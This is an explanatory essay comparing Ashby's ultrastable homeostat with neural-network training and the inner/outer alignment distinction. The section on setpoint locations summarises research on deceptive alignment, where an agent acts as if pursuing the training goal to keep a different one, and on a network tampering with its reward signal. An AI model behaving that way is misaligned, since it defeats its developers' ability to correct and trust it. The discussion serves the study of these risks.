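# Ashby's ultrastability as a model of where training places a neural network's goals

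## Setpoints, training and the two alignment problems

An ultrastable system changes its own internal connections when certain variables leave set limits, and keeps the connections that hold those variables within the limits. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby coined the term "ultrastability" in his work on cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1948 he demonstrated the idea with the homeostat, an electrical machine that rewired itself at random until its variables stayed within bounds. Training an artificial neural network is broadly similar, in that an outer process measures the network's performance and alters its internal connections many thousands of times.

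The resemblance is relevant to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend. Training corrects a network towards a target the designers choose. Once training stops, that target may have no further effect, or the network may have acquired a target of its own, which may differ from the one the designers chose.

### Feedback loops and setpoints

FBSwiki's *Introduction*, an online companion to a control textbook, defines feedback as two or more changing systems influencing each other. Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a sample chapter from another textbook, works through the usual example of a household furnace with a thermostat. The thermostat has a setpoint, the temperature towards which the system corrects. A sensor measures the temperature of the room. A controller calculates the difference between the setpoint and the measurement,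 called the error, and opens the furnace's gas valve when the room is too cold. The furnace shuts off when the room is slightly above the setpoint. Heat then leaks out through the walls until the room is slightly below the setpoint, and the cycle repeats. In the chapter's example, the outside air stays at 50°F and the setpoint starts at 55°F. At six in the morning the setpoint changes to 65°F, and the same furnace then keeps the room cycling around 65°F.

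A controller can also act without measuring the variable it controls, which engineers call open-loop control. The Pearson chapter compares open-loop and feedback versions of a car's cruise control set to 65 miles per hour. The open-loop version holds the throttle at the position that gives 65 on a level road. On a hill with a 1% grade, the car slows to 60 and stays there. With feedback from the speedometer, the car loses about 0.05 miles per hour on the same hill, according to the chapter's equations. The open-loop controller performs well only when the road matches the one its builder assumed.

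Regulation can also occur without an explicit setpoint and comparator. *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system* describes a proposal that independent loops hold body temperature steady without comparing it to any setpoint. Steven Byrnes, who writes on neuroscience and AI safety, makes a similar point about the brain cells that drive hunger.

The thermostat's loop controls the room's temperature, and a slower loop can adjust the thermostat's setting. According to the Pearson chapter, some recent thermostats detect whether anybody is home and learn from the pattern what the temperature should be. The fast loop switches the furnace on and off, while the slow loop revises the setting as data about the household accumulates. Adaptive control, the engineering of controllers that retune themselves, uses the same structure. In their lecture slides *Adaptive Control*, Bernhardsson and Åström call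 the two parts the regular feedback loop and the parameter adjustment loop.

Recent writers also read Ashby this way. *Associative Memory for Non-Stationary Environments* (2025), a paper on artificial memory systems, describes ultrastability as a slow loop around a fast one. The slow loop changes the system's structure only when the fast loop fails to keep an essential variable within bounds. Ashby's essential variables are quantities that must stay within limits for the organism to survive. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026), which applies cybernetics to AI agents, writes the requirement as x(t) ∈ Ω for all t ≥ 0, where x(t) is the system's state at time t and Ω is the region in which the system remains viable. The setpoint in this formula is the whole region, so any state inside it is acceptable.

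The slow loop's lasting effect depends on what it can change. If it only tunes how strongly a controller reacts, the setpoint still comes from outside. But the learning thermostat's slow loop determines the setpoint. If someone disconnects the learning part after it has settled on 65°F, the thermostat will keep the house at 65°F, even if that no longer suits the people who live there.

### How training changes a network

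A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights, which determine how strongly each unit in the network influences the units it feeds. Programmers choose a measure of performance and a procedure that adjusts the weights to improve it, rather than setting the weights by hand.

One such measure is the loss, a number that grows as the network's outputs get further from the desired ones. Gradient descent is the usual way to reduce it. For each weight, the algorithm calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It then repeats the process with the new weights.

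A network with a single weight illustrates the process. Suppose the network multiplies its input by the weight, the input is 2, the desired output is 6, and the loss is the square of the difference between the actual and desired outputs. With a weight of 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. Raising the weight would lower the loss, so gradient descent raises the weight. With a step size of 0.05, the weight moves to 1.8, then 2.28, and continues towards 3. If the weight had started at 5, the same rule would have lowered it towards 3. The desired output of 6 acts as a setpoint, and gradient descent corrects deviations on either side of it.

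In reinforcement learning the measure is a reward, a number that the environment, a program or a human judge assigns to what the network does. Nobody supplies the correct action, so the algorithm tries actions, estimates which changes to the weights would raise the expected total reward, and makes those changes. The network's policy is its rule for turning situations into actions. Developers commonly train large language models by both methods, first with a loss for predicting the next piece of existing text and then with rewards for good answers. "Setpoint" describes a reward less well than it describes a thermostat's target temperature, because training usually pushes reward as high as it can and has no value above which it would push it back down.

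The training process consists of the data or environment, the loss or reward, and the update rule. The training target is whatever the loss or reward scores as success. The process is a feedback loop in which the network's behaviour determines the score, the score determines the change in the weights, and the weights determine the next behaviour. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) also treats learning as a dynamical system, one that updates its parameters in sequence from the available data, and traces historical links between reinforcement learning and adaptive control. A network that acts on an environment, such as a robot's policy, is part of two loops. In the fast loop, the network acts, observes the result and acts again. In the slow loop, the training process changes the weights. An image classifier that gives one label per picture has only the slow loop.

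A frozen network is a trained network whose weights no longer change. It has lost the slow loop but can keep the fast one. For example, a frozen policy that steers a robot still receives a new camera image after every movement. In the one-weight example, the frozen network contains only the weight, 3, and no record of the 6 in the training data. If someone changed the weight to 2, the network would answer 4 from then on, whereas continued training would bring the weight back to 3.

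### The training target and the learned goal

Larger networks may contain more than fixed responses. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a system's purpose, which is what a process has optimized it to do, from its goal, which is what the system itself optimizes for. The paper's example of a purpose without a goal is a bottle cap. The cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but it does no searching itself. Image classifiers, too, generally have a purpose but no goal.

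Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible weights. They call it the base optimizer, and its criterion the base objective. A trained network could also qualify, for instance by predicting the results of several plans and choosing among them. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and its criterion the mesa-objective.

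The base objective is the training target. A learned goal is an outcome that the trained network itself steers towards. This is somewhat broader than a mesa-objective, because a network might steer towards an outcome without any internal search. Hubinger and colleagues allow for this possibility. They assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, but say it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient.

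Programmers specify the base objective, and the mesa-objective is whatever objective the base optimizer finds that produces good performance in training. Once training ends, the network's output no longer depends on the base objective, though it tends to score well on it because training selected the network for doing so. When circumstances change, pursuing the mesa-objective may no longer score well on the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, with a reward of 1 for reaching a door. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same reward in these mazes. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to the doors, go to the red objects just as competently, or fail altogether.

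The paper offers evolution as a parallel. Natural selection favoured genetic fitness, but it produced humans who care about food, company and sex and who sometimes decide not to have children. The paper presents this as an evocative analogy that would not hold up under close scrutiny, but also as something of an existence proof. The example does show that a selecting process can produce a goal-directed system whose goals differ from the criterion of selection. It gives little evidence of how often gradient descent would do the same.

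Outer alignment is the match between what the designers want and the training target, and inner alignment is the match between the training target and the learned goal. Hubinger and colleagues treat these as independent problems, and a thermostat can illustrate the difference. The Pearson chapter describes one set to 68°F in a living room with a roaring fire, while somebody in the study sits in the cold. This resembles a failure of outer alignment, because the loop does what its sensor and setpoint require, but the temperature beside the fire is a poor stand-in for the comfort of the house. An ordinary thermostat has no counterpart to inner misalignment, since its owner sets the dial directly. A thermostat that learns its own setting does have one. If it learned during a week when the family was ill and wanted extra heat, it could keep the house too warm after they recovered.

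### Four possible locations for the setpoint

Suppose a training process corrects a network towards some target until the network performs well, and the designers then freeze the network. The setpoint could be in any of four places.

The goal may exist only in the training process. The frozen network would then be like the bottle cap or the open-loop cruise control, a set of responses that past corrections shaped but that are no longer adjusted to meet any target. Such an agent might solve its mazes by memorising a sequence of turns. If someone moved the door, the agent would make the same turns and stop in front of a wall.

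The network may instead have acquired a copy of the training target. Hubinger and colleagues call this internalization. Training adjusts the network's objective until it agrees with the base objective in new situations as well as familiar ones. The maze agent would then look for doors of any colour and find another way round when something blocked its path.

A network can also acquire a setpoint that differs from the training target but coincided with it during training. The agent that seeks red objects is an example. It would be as persistent as the agent with a faithful copy of the target, and would get around obstacles to reach the wrong place.

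The remaining possibility is that the network reads the training signal, or other evidence of what the training process scores as success, and pursues whatever it finds there. Its setpoint would then come from outside the network. In what Hubinger and colleagues call corrigible alignment, the network learns about the base objective from its inputs, and its own objective comes to "point to" that information. It can also come to point to the wrong thing. The Pearson chapter retells a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a thermometer reading below 300°. His supervisor found him holding the thermometer under a cold tap while the batch overheated. A network that steered by its reward signal might interfere with the signal in the same way, though researchers dispute whether training with reward produces networks that pursue reward.

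A network could also use information about the training signal to pursue a different goal, which Hubinger and colleagues call deceptive alignment. In their example, training rewards an agent on a small grid for reaching corner A, but the agent's own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. It will run five times, and training can modify it only after the first two runs. If it goes to B at the start, training will change its goal and it will have reached B once. If it goes to A twice, its goal stays the same and it can reach B in the remaining three runs. An agent that knew this would reach B more often by acting during training as though A were its goal. Its setpoint differs from the training target, even though it represents that target accurately. The example assumes both the goal and the knowledge, so it shows that the strategy is coherent but not that training would produce such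 an agent.

A network could perform well during training in any of these cases. Telling them apart requires changing something that affects each case differently, such as using a blue door or blocking a corridor, and observing which outcome, if any, the frozen network returns to. Inspecting the weights is a less direct test than it may appear, because a system can regulate without storing a target in any one place. In human thermoregulation, according to *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, each response has its own threshold, such as the temperature at which sweating begins, and the responses together produce the overall balance point. A network could in principle steer towards an outcome through a similar combination of many local responses, and a search for a single stored goal would miss this.

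The location may also shift during training. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network might first learn to pursue proxies, simpler goals that are correlated with the training target, and only later, if at all, adopt the target itself. If it became deceptive before then, its good behaviour would remove most of the pressure on its goal to change, so further training might leave that goal where it was.

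## How the homeostat works and what its experiments recorded

It is hard to read a neural network's goals, if it has any, directly from its trained weights. The homeostat is easier to study because Ashby set its limits himself and recorded the changes in its connections. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) used the machine to test an explanation of learning. He assumed that the brain is a mechanism and asked why learning usually improves an animal's behaviour, even though no nerve cell knows what the animal is doing.

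### Adaptive behaviour

Ashby's standard example is a kitten that meets a fire for the first time. It may sniff at the fire, dab at it with a paw, stalk it or walk almost into it. A cold kitten may also sit too far away to get warm. An experienced cat sits where its skin is neither too hot nor too cold. It moves back when the fire burns fiercer and closer when it burns low.

To define improvement without relying on an observer's opinion, Ashby called behaviour adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within physiological limits. In the cat's case, the variable is skin temperature. He rejected the idea that an animal behaves adaptively if it "responds correctly to a stimulus", because "correctly" would mean only what the experimenter thinks the animal ought to do.

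The body's inborn regulation meets the same definition. Ashby puts the limits for blood glucose at about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. When the level falls below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose. When the level rises too far, the pancreas releases more insulin and the liver removes glucose from the blood. The cat's movements around the hearth and the release of adrenaline both count as adaptive, though the first works through the environment and the second mostly inside the body.

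The definition also covers much of human life. Ashby went through a car part by part, noting, for example, that the springs reduce the stresses on the passengers' bones. He also raised a doubtful case, asking whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes. He left the question open and applied the definition mainly to simpler creatures.

Ashby then equates adaptive behaviour with the behaviour of a stable system, one that returns to its resting state after a disturbance. The region of stability is the set of states in which every essential variable is within its limits. The problem of learning becomes how a machine with chaotically arranged parts could make itself stable without outside help. Ashby's example is a randomly assembled thermostat that rearranges its own parts until it controls the temperature. By his estimate, a thermostat assembled at random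 has an even chance of being stable, but the odds usually get worse as the number of variables grows.

### Fields and step-mechanisms

Ashby describes a machine's behaviour with a "field", a map of the path the machine will follow from each possible state. A pendulum's state consists of its angle and angular velocity, and its field shows how both will change from any starting point. If someone lengthens the string from 40 to 60 centimetres, the paths change. The string's length is a parameter because it stays constant while the pendulum swings but affects how it swings. Ashby concludes that when a machine switches from one regular way of behaving to another, some parameter must have changed.

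If nobody adjusts the machine, the change must come from inside it. Ashby attributes it to step-mechanisms, which he called "step-functions" in the first edition. A step-mechanism is an internal parameter that stays constant until a limit is crossed, then jumps to a new value. The resistance of an electrical fuse, for instance, stays low until the current reaches a certain strength, then becomes very high. Ashby thought such jumps were common in nature, since almost any machine will break somewhere if its variables move far enough from their usual values. An observer who could see only the machine's other variables would think its behaviour had changed spontaneously.

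In the first edition, an ultrastable system is one whose present state determines what it does next and which contains many step-mechanisms. Ashby explains the process with a system of two main variables, whose state is a point on a plane. The limits form a closed boundary around part of the plane. The point follows a path in the first field, reaches the boundary and triggers a step-mechanism, which replaces the field with another. The second field also carries the point to the boundary. The third contains a stable resting state, but the path from the point's current position crosses the boundary, so this field is replaced too. In the fourth, the path leads to a resting state inside the boundary. The point stops there, no more step-mechanisms change, and the fourth field remains.

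Ashby calls a field "terminal" if it does not lead the system to one of its limits. The process does not compare fields or search for the best one. Whether a field lasts also depends on where the system is when the field appears, so the third field was lost even though it had a resting state.

### The machine

Battle's *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom* dates the homeostat's completion to March 1948. It stood in the laboratory of Barnwood House, a mental hospital on the outskirts of Gloucester. Time's *Science* section reported that the machine looked like four storage batteries set in a square, with a small magnet swinging over each.

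Each of the four units has a magnet that turns on a pivot and carries a wire. The tip of the wire dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end. The electrodes create a voltage gradient along the trough, so the wire's voltage depends on how far the magnet has turned from its central position. This voltage controls the output current of a valve, or vacuum tube. The current is roughly proportional to the magnet's deviation from the centre, and it reverses when the magnet crosses to the other side.

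Each unit sends its output to the other three, where it flows through coils that push on their magnets. A fourth coil in each unit can feed the unit's output back to its own magnet. The total push on a magnet is roughly proportional to the sum of the currents in its coils. Each current passes through two controls before it reaches a coil. A commutator sets its polarity, which determines the direction in which a given movement of the sending magnet pushes the receiving magnet. A potentiometer sets what fraction of the current gets through. With four coils in each of four units, the machine has sixteen connections and thirty-two controls.

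Battle reproduces Ashby's equation for the movement of unit i:

ẍᵢ = h Σₖ aᵢₖxₖ − jẋᵢ

Here xᵢ is the unit's deviation, ẋᵢ its velocity and ẍᵢ its acceleration. The number aᵢₖ combines the polarity and strength of the connection from unit k to unit i. The constant h scales the effect of the coils, and j represents drag.

For a single unit that feeds only into itself, the equation becomes ẍ = hax − jẋ. If a is negative, the coil pushes the magnet back whenever it leaves the centre, drag slows it, and it comes to rest at the centre. If a is positive, the coil pushes the magnet further out, and the push grows with the deviation. Ashby calls this a runaway. With several units, the outcome depends on how all the connections combine. When the combination is stable, the four magnets come to rest at the centre, and if someone pushes one away, their joint movements bring it back.

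The machine described so far has only fixed connections. To make it ultrastable, Ashby routed the inputs through uniselectors, rotary stepping switches that replace the hand controls. Each unit has one uniselector with 25 positions, and each position gives a different set of values for the connections. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers. The four uniselectors together provide 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.

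A relay in each unit closes when the magnet is about 45 degrees from the centre. While the relay stays closed, a separate device moves the uniselector to its next position at regular intervals. Each new setting therefore has to bring the magnet back inside the limit before the next step is due. When it does, the relay opens and the uniselector stays where it is.

The two loops have different targets. The fast loop, formed by the magnets and their connections, returns each magnet to the centre when it is stable. The relays in the slow loop respond only when a magnet reaches a 45-degree limit, so the slow loop does nothing whether a magnet is at 40 degrees or at rest in the centre.

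### Reversed connections

Ashby published tracings in which one line shows a magnet's position and another marks each movement of the uniselector with a stroke. The operator tested for stability by pushing a magnet aside to see whether it returned.

The simplest tracing shows one unit feeding into itself through its uniselector. The unit was stable at first, and the magnet promptly returned after a push. The operator then reversed the polarity of the connection, and the magnet ran past its limit. The uniselector moved once, to a value that happened to be stable, and the magnet returned to the centre. The operator reversed the polarity again, which made that value unsuitable. This time three positions failed to bring the magnet back and the fourth succeeded. If roughly half the values on the uniselector were negative, success on the first try or the fourth would be unsurprising.

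In the next tracing, two units act on each other. The operator controlled the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 by hand, while a uniselector controlled the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. When the operator reversed the connection from 1 to 2, both magnets became unstable, and the first new setting of the uniselector made them stable again. An upward movement of magnet 2, which had moved magnet 1 up before the reversal, now moved it down. The uniselector had reversed the connection from 2 to 1, which compensated for the operator's reversal. When the operator reversed the connection from 1 to 2 a second time, the uniselector had to change three times before the magnets were stable. Ashby compares the machine here with a rat that has learned to find food down the right fork of a maze. If the rat is moved to a maze with food only down the left fork, it usually learns to reverse its choice.

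Ashby also joined three units in a ring, with unit 1 acting on 2, 2 on 3, and 3 on 1. A push on one magnet returns around the ring as an opposing force only if an odd number of the connections reverse its direction. At the start, only the fixed connection from 3 to 1 reversed it, and the ring was stable. The operator then reversed the hand-controlled connection from 2 to 3, and the two reversals made the ring unstable. The uniselector moved until it reached a setting that reversed the connection from 1 to 2. This third reversal made the ring stable again. Ashby sees the same sequence when an experimenter alters the environment after an animal has established a reaction, and the animal's nervous system reorganises itself to compensate.

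These tracings show that the machine can regain its stability after a change that would leave an ordinary machine out of control. In each case the repair occurred somewhere other than the damage, because the uniselector had no access to the connection the operator had reversed. But Ashby presents individual tracings as typical examples, and they do not establish how often a search fails or how long one usually takes. They also do not show that brains learn this way, which he argued separately, using evidence from animal behaviour.

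### The reversed autopilot

Ashby uses an automatic pilot to explain the difference between a stable system and an ultrastable one. The autopilot keeps an aeroplane level by operating its ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings that make it roll. When the plane rolls right, a correctly connected autopilot rolls it back left. A homeostat connected in the same way would also do this if it had a gyroscope to sense the roll, though Ashby admits it would not be well suited to the job.

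He then imagines that someone has connected the ailerons in reverse. After a small disturbance, the ordinary autopilot increases the roll and keeps increasing it. The homeostat also increases the roll at first. But when the deviation reaches the limit, its step-mechanisms begin to change, and the first suitable setting brings the plane back to level. From then on, the homeostat corrects disturbances in the ordinary way.

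The plane example is a thought experiment, although the tracings do record the homeostat's response to a reversed connection. The example also assumes that the plane survives until a suitable setting appears. Ashby states the corresponding requirement for living things when he applies the theory to *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal. The limits that trigger a change must be closer to the normal values than the limits at which the animal dies.

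A designer must connect an ordinary autopilot carefully but could connect an ultrastable one at random. Ashby calculates that a linear system of a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correctly adjusted parameters to be stable. For an ultrastable system of the same size, the designer would have to specify only about six things, though the system may then take a very long time to find a stable setting.

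### The glass fibre

After finishing the homeostat, Ashby tested it with complications that nobody had considered while building it. In one test, three units were running together stably. The operator joined the magnets of units 1 and 2 with a light glass fibre, so that they could move only together. This made the system unstable, and the uniselectors moved until they reached settings that made it stable again. The operator confirmed this by pushing a magnet and watching it return. When the operator gently lifted the fibre away, the system became unstable again.

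Removing the fibre did not restore the original stability, because the connections had changed while it was attached. The new settings worked only with the fibre, and Ashby notes that the machine was using the constraint to stay stable. He considers this inevitable. The process rejects settings according to how the whole system behaves, so anything that affects the system during the search affects which settings remain, even if the builder never thought of it.

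The uniselectors were still working when the fibre came off, so the instability could set off another search. If someone had disconnected them first, the magnets would have been left with the connections that suited the fibre, and nothing would have replaced those connections when they no longer kept the machine stable. A test with the fibre in place would not have revealed this problem, because the machine was stable under that condition.

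### Terminal fields that are not stable

Ashby states that an ultrastable system selects fields that are stable within the region its limits surround, but he adds that this is not rigorously true. With a little ingenuity, he writes, one can devise "bizarre" fields that are terminal without being stable. A few pages later he nonetheless describes the terminal field as always stable, and he returns to the exceptions only in chapter 13.

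The exceptions are possible because the step-mechanisms respond when the system crosses a limit, and a system can stay within its limits without being stable. A ball balanced on top of a hill is an example, if the hill is surrounded by a fence and the landscape changes when the ball hits it. As long as the ball stays exactly on the summit, the landscape will not change, even though a light push would send the ball into the fence. The same is true if the ball sits in a small hollow with steep slopes everywhere else. In both cases the search has stopped because the one path the ball took avoided the fence, but stability also depends on what would happen along neighbouring paths.

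Ashby lists five conditions in his account of trial and error. Three of them are that the organism makes trials only when something irritates it, that each trial is merely different from the previous one and not better, and that the process stops at the first trial that relieves the irritation. So no further trial tests whether the relief would survive a change in circumstances.

The terminal fields Ashby describes in chapter 13 include some in which the system circles endlessly without settling, some with several resting states, and some whose resting state is close to the limit. His solution is to add small, occasional disturbances in random directions. If the resting state is near the edge of the region rather than the centre, a small push can carry the system over the limit, and the field disappears. A cycle that passes close to the edge is also at risk. Over many disturbances, the fields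 that remain tend to have compact resting states near the centre. Ashby considers such disturbances inseparable from practical existence and compares their effect to "roughing it".

This makes his original claim more plausible, but only as a tendency. The disturbances have to be strong enough to expose a poor field but weak enough to leave a good one in place. They also have to come in enough directions, since a field may withstand a push to the left but fail after a push to the right. Poor fields are replaced only while the step-mechanisms can still change. Otherwise, a push that exposes a poor field leads to a runaway.

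The homeostat could not demonstrate much of this, because its resting state is always at the centre, but Ashby recorded a related effect. He connected unit 1 to unit 2 through unit 2's uniselector, and the operator repeatedly pushed magnet 1 through a fixed angle. Whenever the connection was strong enough for the push to carry magnet 2 to its limit, the uniselector moved to a new setting. After the fourth change, the push moved magnet 2 only slightly, and that setting remained. A second tracing, with the two units acting on each other, also ended with a setting at which the push no longer carried magnet 2 to its limit.

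Ashby offers this as an explanation of habituation, the tendency of animals to respond less and less to a repeated stimulus. Large responses are more likely than small ones to destroy the settings that produce them. In the one-way version, unit 2 had no connection back to unit 1, so it could not have counteracted the operator's pushes. The search ended when the pushes had little effect on unit 2. A unit can therefore keep the relay from changing its settings either by correcting a disturbance or by barely responding to it.

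Battle got a similar result with a robot. Ashby had speculated about a mobile homeostat that would seek bright light, and Battle built one with two homeostat units, each driving a motor. Four photocells detected a single lamp. The main essential variable was the level of illumination. The robot checked this level every three seconds and switched to new random connections if it was below a minimum. Battle classed a configuration as stable if it lasted twenty checks, or one minute. The robot also had fixed behaviours for backing away after it hit the lamp and for returning to a set distance if it strayed too far. It switched to new random connections in both cases.

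The robot reached many stable configurations, but in many of them it just spun on the spot. Battle calls these configurations degenerate and observes that staying still is often the easiest way to keep the illumination constant. He was more interested in a configuration that made the robot drive backwards in circles around the lamp, taking about 6.7 seconds per orbit. The illumination never fell below the minimum during a 30-second recording. His equations had a solution with the lamp on the robot's right, where it was during the orbit, but none when he swapped the two sides.

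Spinning and orbiting both satisfied the rule that Battle had programmed. He preferred orbiting because he also wanted the robot to seek the light, but the rule did not include that aim. Spinning robots differ from Ashby's bizarre fields because a spinning robot might be stable, but in both cases the search ended at the first arrangement that kept a measured variable within bounds, whatever else that arrangement did.

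### The 1960 definition

In the second edition of his book, Ashby (1960) gave the ultrastable system and the homeostat separate chapters. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Ultrastable System* reproduces the new definition, which describes two feedback loops. In the primary loop, the environment and a "reacting part" affect each other continuously through sensory and motor channels. The second loop works intermittently and much more slowly. It runs from the environment to certain variables, and from these to step-mechanisms that change only when the variables go outside given limits. The step-mechanisms act as parameters of the reacting part and so determine how it responds to the environment.

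The first edition defined an ultrastable system by what it contains, without mentioning an organism or an environment. The 1960 definition specifies which part acts on which, and places the variables that trigger a change outside the part that produces the behaviour. The homeostat does not show this separation clearly, because a magnet's position belongs to the fast loop and also triggers the uniselector. Battle's robot is closer to the 1960 definition, because its motors move it while a separate measurement of light determines whether its connections change.

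The kitten example fits the two-loop version well. In the fast loop, the kitten sees the fire, moves and sees it from a new position. In the slow loop, the fire heats the kitten's skin, and if the skin becomes too hot, something in the nervous system changes how the kitten responds to fires. Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, presents ultrastability to students in this form, in which the environment affects the essential variables and they act on the parameters behind the animal's behaviour.

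Di Paolo also questions the word "essential". He asks how a variable essential to survival can go out of bounds without killing the animal, and in what sense it was essential if the animal survives. Ashby's remark about *Stentor* gives a partial answer, because it separates the limit that triggers a change from the limit that kills. The slow loop responds to a warning level inside the range of survival, and it protects the animal only as well as that level indicates danger.

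Scholars disagree about how much the revision changed Ashby's theory. *Interpreting Ashby*, a commentary on Stefano Franchi's article about simulating the homeostat, argues that the second edition supports Franchi's association of Ashby with heteronomy, or government from outside, but that the first edition allows the opposite interpretation, in which the system governs itself.

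## Where Ashby located a system's goal

Whether an ultrastable system governs itself depends partly on what determines its goal. In the 1952 edition of his book, Ashby came to this question after applying his theory to experiments on animals. In one, O. H. Mowrer put a rat into a box with an electrified grill for a floor and a pedal that stopped the shocks at once. When the shocks began, the rat jumped, ran, squealed and bit the grill, and eventually pressed the pedal. After ten trials it usually went straight to the pedal.

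According to Ashby, the shocks excite the rat's brain strongly enough to trigger step-mechanisms, which keep changing until a shock produces a movement that ends it. He describes the rat's goal as zero voltage on the grill, and the homeostat's as the central position of its magnets. Pressing the pedal happened to work in that box, but it is not part of the rat's goal. Both goals stayed the same throughout, so Ashby added a short section, "The control of aim", on how a goal could change.

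### The limits and the sensor

The most direct way to change the goal is to move the limits. Suppose the step-mechanisms stay constant while a variable x is between 0 and 5, and the system has found connections that hold x at 3. If the limits move to 15 and 20, a value of 3 will trigger the step-mechanisms. The system will lose its old connections and search until it finds new ones that hold x between 15 and 20.

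Ashby's other method keeps the limits fixed and changes how the system receives information. An ultrastable system U acts on a quantity a in its surroundings. A device R, which Ashby compares to a sense organ, converts a into a signal and sends it to U. The step-mechanisms in U change whenever the signal goes below 0 or above 10.

Suppose R sends the signal 5a − 20. The signal is 0 when a is 4 and 10 when a is 6, so a set of connections will last only if it holds a between 4 and 6. Ashby calls this system "5-seeking", after the middle of the range. If R sends 5a + 5 instead, the signal is 0 when a is −1 and 10 when a is 1. The system becomes "0-seeking", although its own limits are still 0 and 10.

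In general, if the signal is 5a + b, the system will hold a between −b/5 and (10 − b)/5. Raising b by 5 lowers both ends of the range by 1. Ashby concludes that anything that controls b controls the goal. With the same limits, doubling the multiplier to 10 would narrow the range from two units to one.

He adds more practical examples using a mobile machine that seeks bright light. If its light passes through a red filter, it will seek red places, because green places will then appear dark to it. With a green filter, it will seek green places. If a device converts temperature into light, the same machine will seek heat, or cold if the conversion is reversed. Someone who examined only the machine could tell that it seeks a strong signal but not what it would approach.

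Ashby assumes here that the step-mechanisms can still change. If they cannot, the result depends on how the sensor changes. Suppose the search ended with connections that change a at a rate of 5 minus the signal, and those connections are now fixed. With a signal of 5a − 20, the rate is 25 − 5a, so a settles at 5. If the signal becomes 5a + 5, the rate becomes −5a and a settles at 0, so the system has a new goal without a new search.

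Suppose instead that we reverse the sensor, so the signal becomes 30 − 5a. The signal is still between 0 and 10 only when a is between 4 and 6, so the limits define the same goal as before. But the rate is now 5a − 25, so any disturbance grows, as it would with the reversed autopilot, unless a working slow loop replaces the connections.

Ashby's slow loop changes the connections and leaves the limits where they are. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* instead describes ultrastability as having a slow loop that revises the region of viability when the system keeps crossing its boundary. In a house too draughty to heat to 65°F, a thermostat of Ashby's kind would keep changing its connections, while the other kind could replace its original goal with a minimum of 55°F and stop.

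A change inside the body can also change an animal's goal. Ashby suggests that a sex hormone acts on a mammal's brain as a parameter, and that its presence or absence would be enough to switch the animal between two complicated patterns of behaviour. The complexity comes from the nervous system, so a simple signal can select the goal of a system that pursues that goal in complicated ways.

It can be hard to tell which variables have limits. Ashby cites an operation in which Marina cut two of the muscles that turn a monkey's eyeball and reattached them in crossed positions. The muscle that had turned the eye outwards now turned it inwards. After the wound healed, the monkey's two eyes still moved together. To explain this by ultrastability, Ashby has to assume that departures from binocular vision excite the brain enough to trigger step-mechanisms. The recovery is consistent with that assumption,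 but limits on some other variable that depends on binocular vision could have produced it too.

### The trainer experiment

Mowrer's pedal determined which response would end the shocks. Ashby played a similar role himself in an experiment with the homeostat. He joined three units and added a "trainer", who pushed magnet 1 and watched magnet 2. If magnet 2 did not move in the opposite direction, the trainer forced magnet 3 past its limit.

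On the first test, magnet 2 moved in the same direction as magnet 1, so the trainer pushed magnet 3 over, and the machine's connections changed. The same thing happened on the second test. On the third, magnet 2 moved in the opposite direction to magnet 1, as required, so the trainer left magnet 3 alone. The machine gave the required response again on the fourth and fifth tests.

Throughout the experiment, the machine regulated the positions of its magnets. The requirement that magnets 1 and 2 move in opposite directions was only in the trainer's rule, so no relay detected whether it was met. The machine acquired connections under which a push on magnet 1 moved magnet 2 the other way. It kept them because, with them in place, the trainer stopped pushing magnet 3.

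If the trainer left, the opposite response would continue as long as nothing changed the connections. But if a fault made magnet 2 follow magnet 1 again without driving any magnet to its limit, the machine would not correct it. If a magnet did reach its limit, the machine would search for new connections whether or not they preserved the trained response.

The same connections produced the successes in the last three tests, so those successes are not independent. The mechanism is a better reason to accept Ashby's explanation. Because the pushes depended on the response, they removed connections that gave the wrong response and spared those that gave the right one. Ashby makes the same point with a dog punished for jumping into a chair, where stopping the punishment after the right action matters as much as giving it after the wrong one.

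For Ashby, training therefore requires feedback, meaning that the animal's behaviour affects what happens to it next. In Pavlov's conditioning experiments, the experimenter fixed every stimulus before the session began, so the animal's behaviour could not affect the food. Grindley, by contrast, sounded a buzzer and gave a guinea pig a carrot only if it turned its head to the right. Culler and colleagues added feedback partway through an experiment. At first they sounded a tone and shocked a dog's leg whatever the dog did, and the tone came to produce general struggling. They then withheld the shock if the dog raised its foot at the tone, and the struggling quickly narrowed to a precise bend of the leg.

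Ashby points out that an experimenter often has two roles in such work. He first plans the experiment and decides its rules. Then he takes part in it by following those rules, which makes him part of its mechanism. An untrained assistant who followed the instructions blindly, or an automatic device, could replace him in the second role. In one experiment, a sheet of glass filled that role by separating a pike from some minnows, so that the pike struck the glass every time it dashed at them.

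Once the rules are fixed, the trainer and the homeostat form a single determinate system. For Ashby, saying that the trainer punished the machine then means that the combined system was unstable with its current connections. He sets aside the experimenter's first role, choosing the rules. This is reasonable in an account of how the machine adapts, but it leaves out the decision to require opposite movement. Ashby could have enforced the reverse rule on the same machine with the same limits. Similarly, in neural-network training, a developer chooses the reward and a program applies it, and the program needs no information about why the developer chose it.

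### Genes and natural selection

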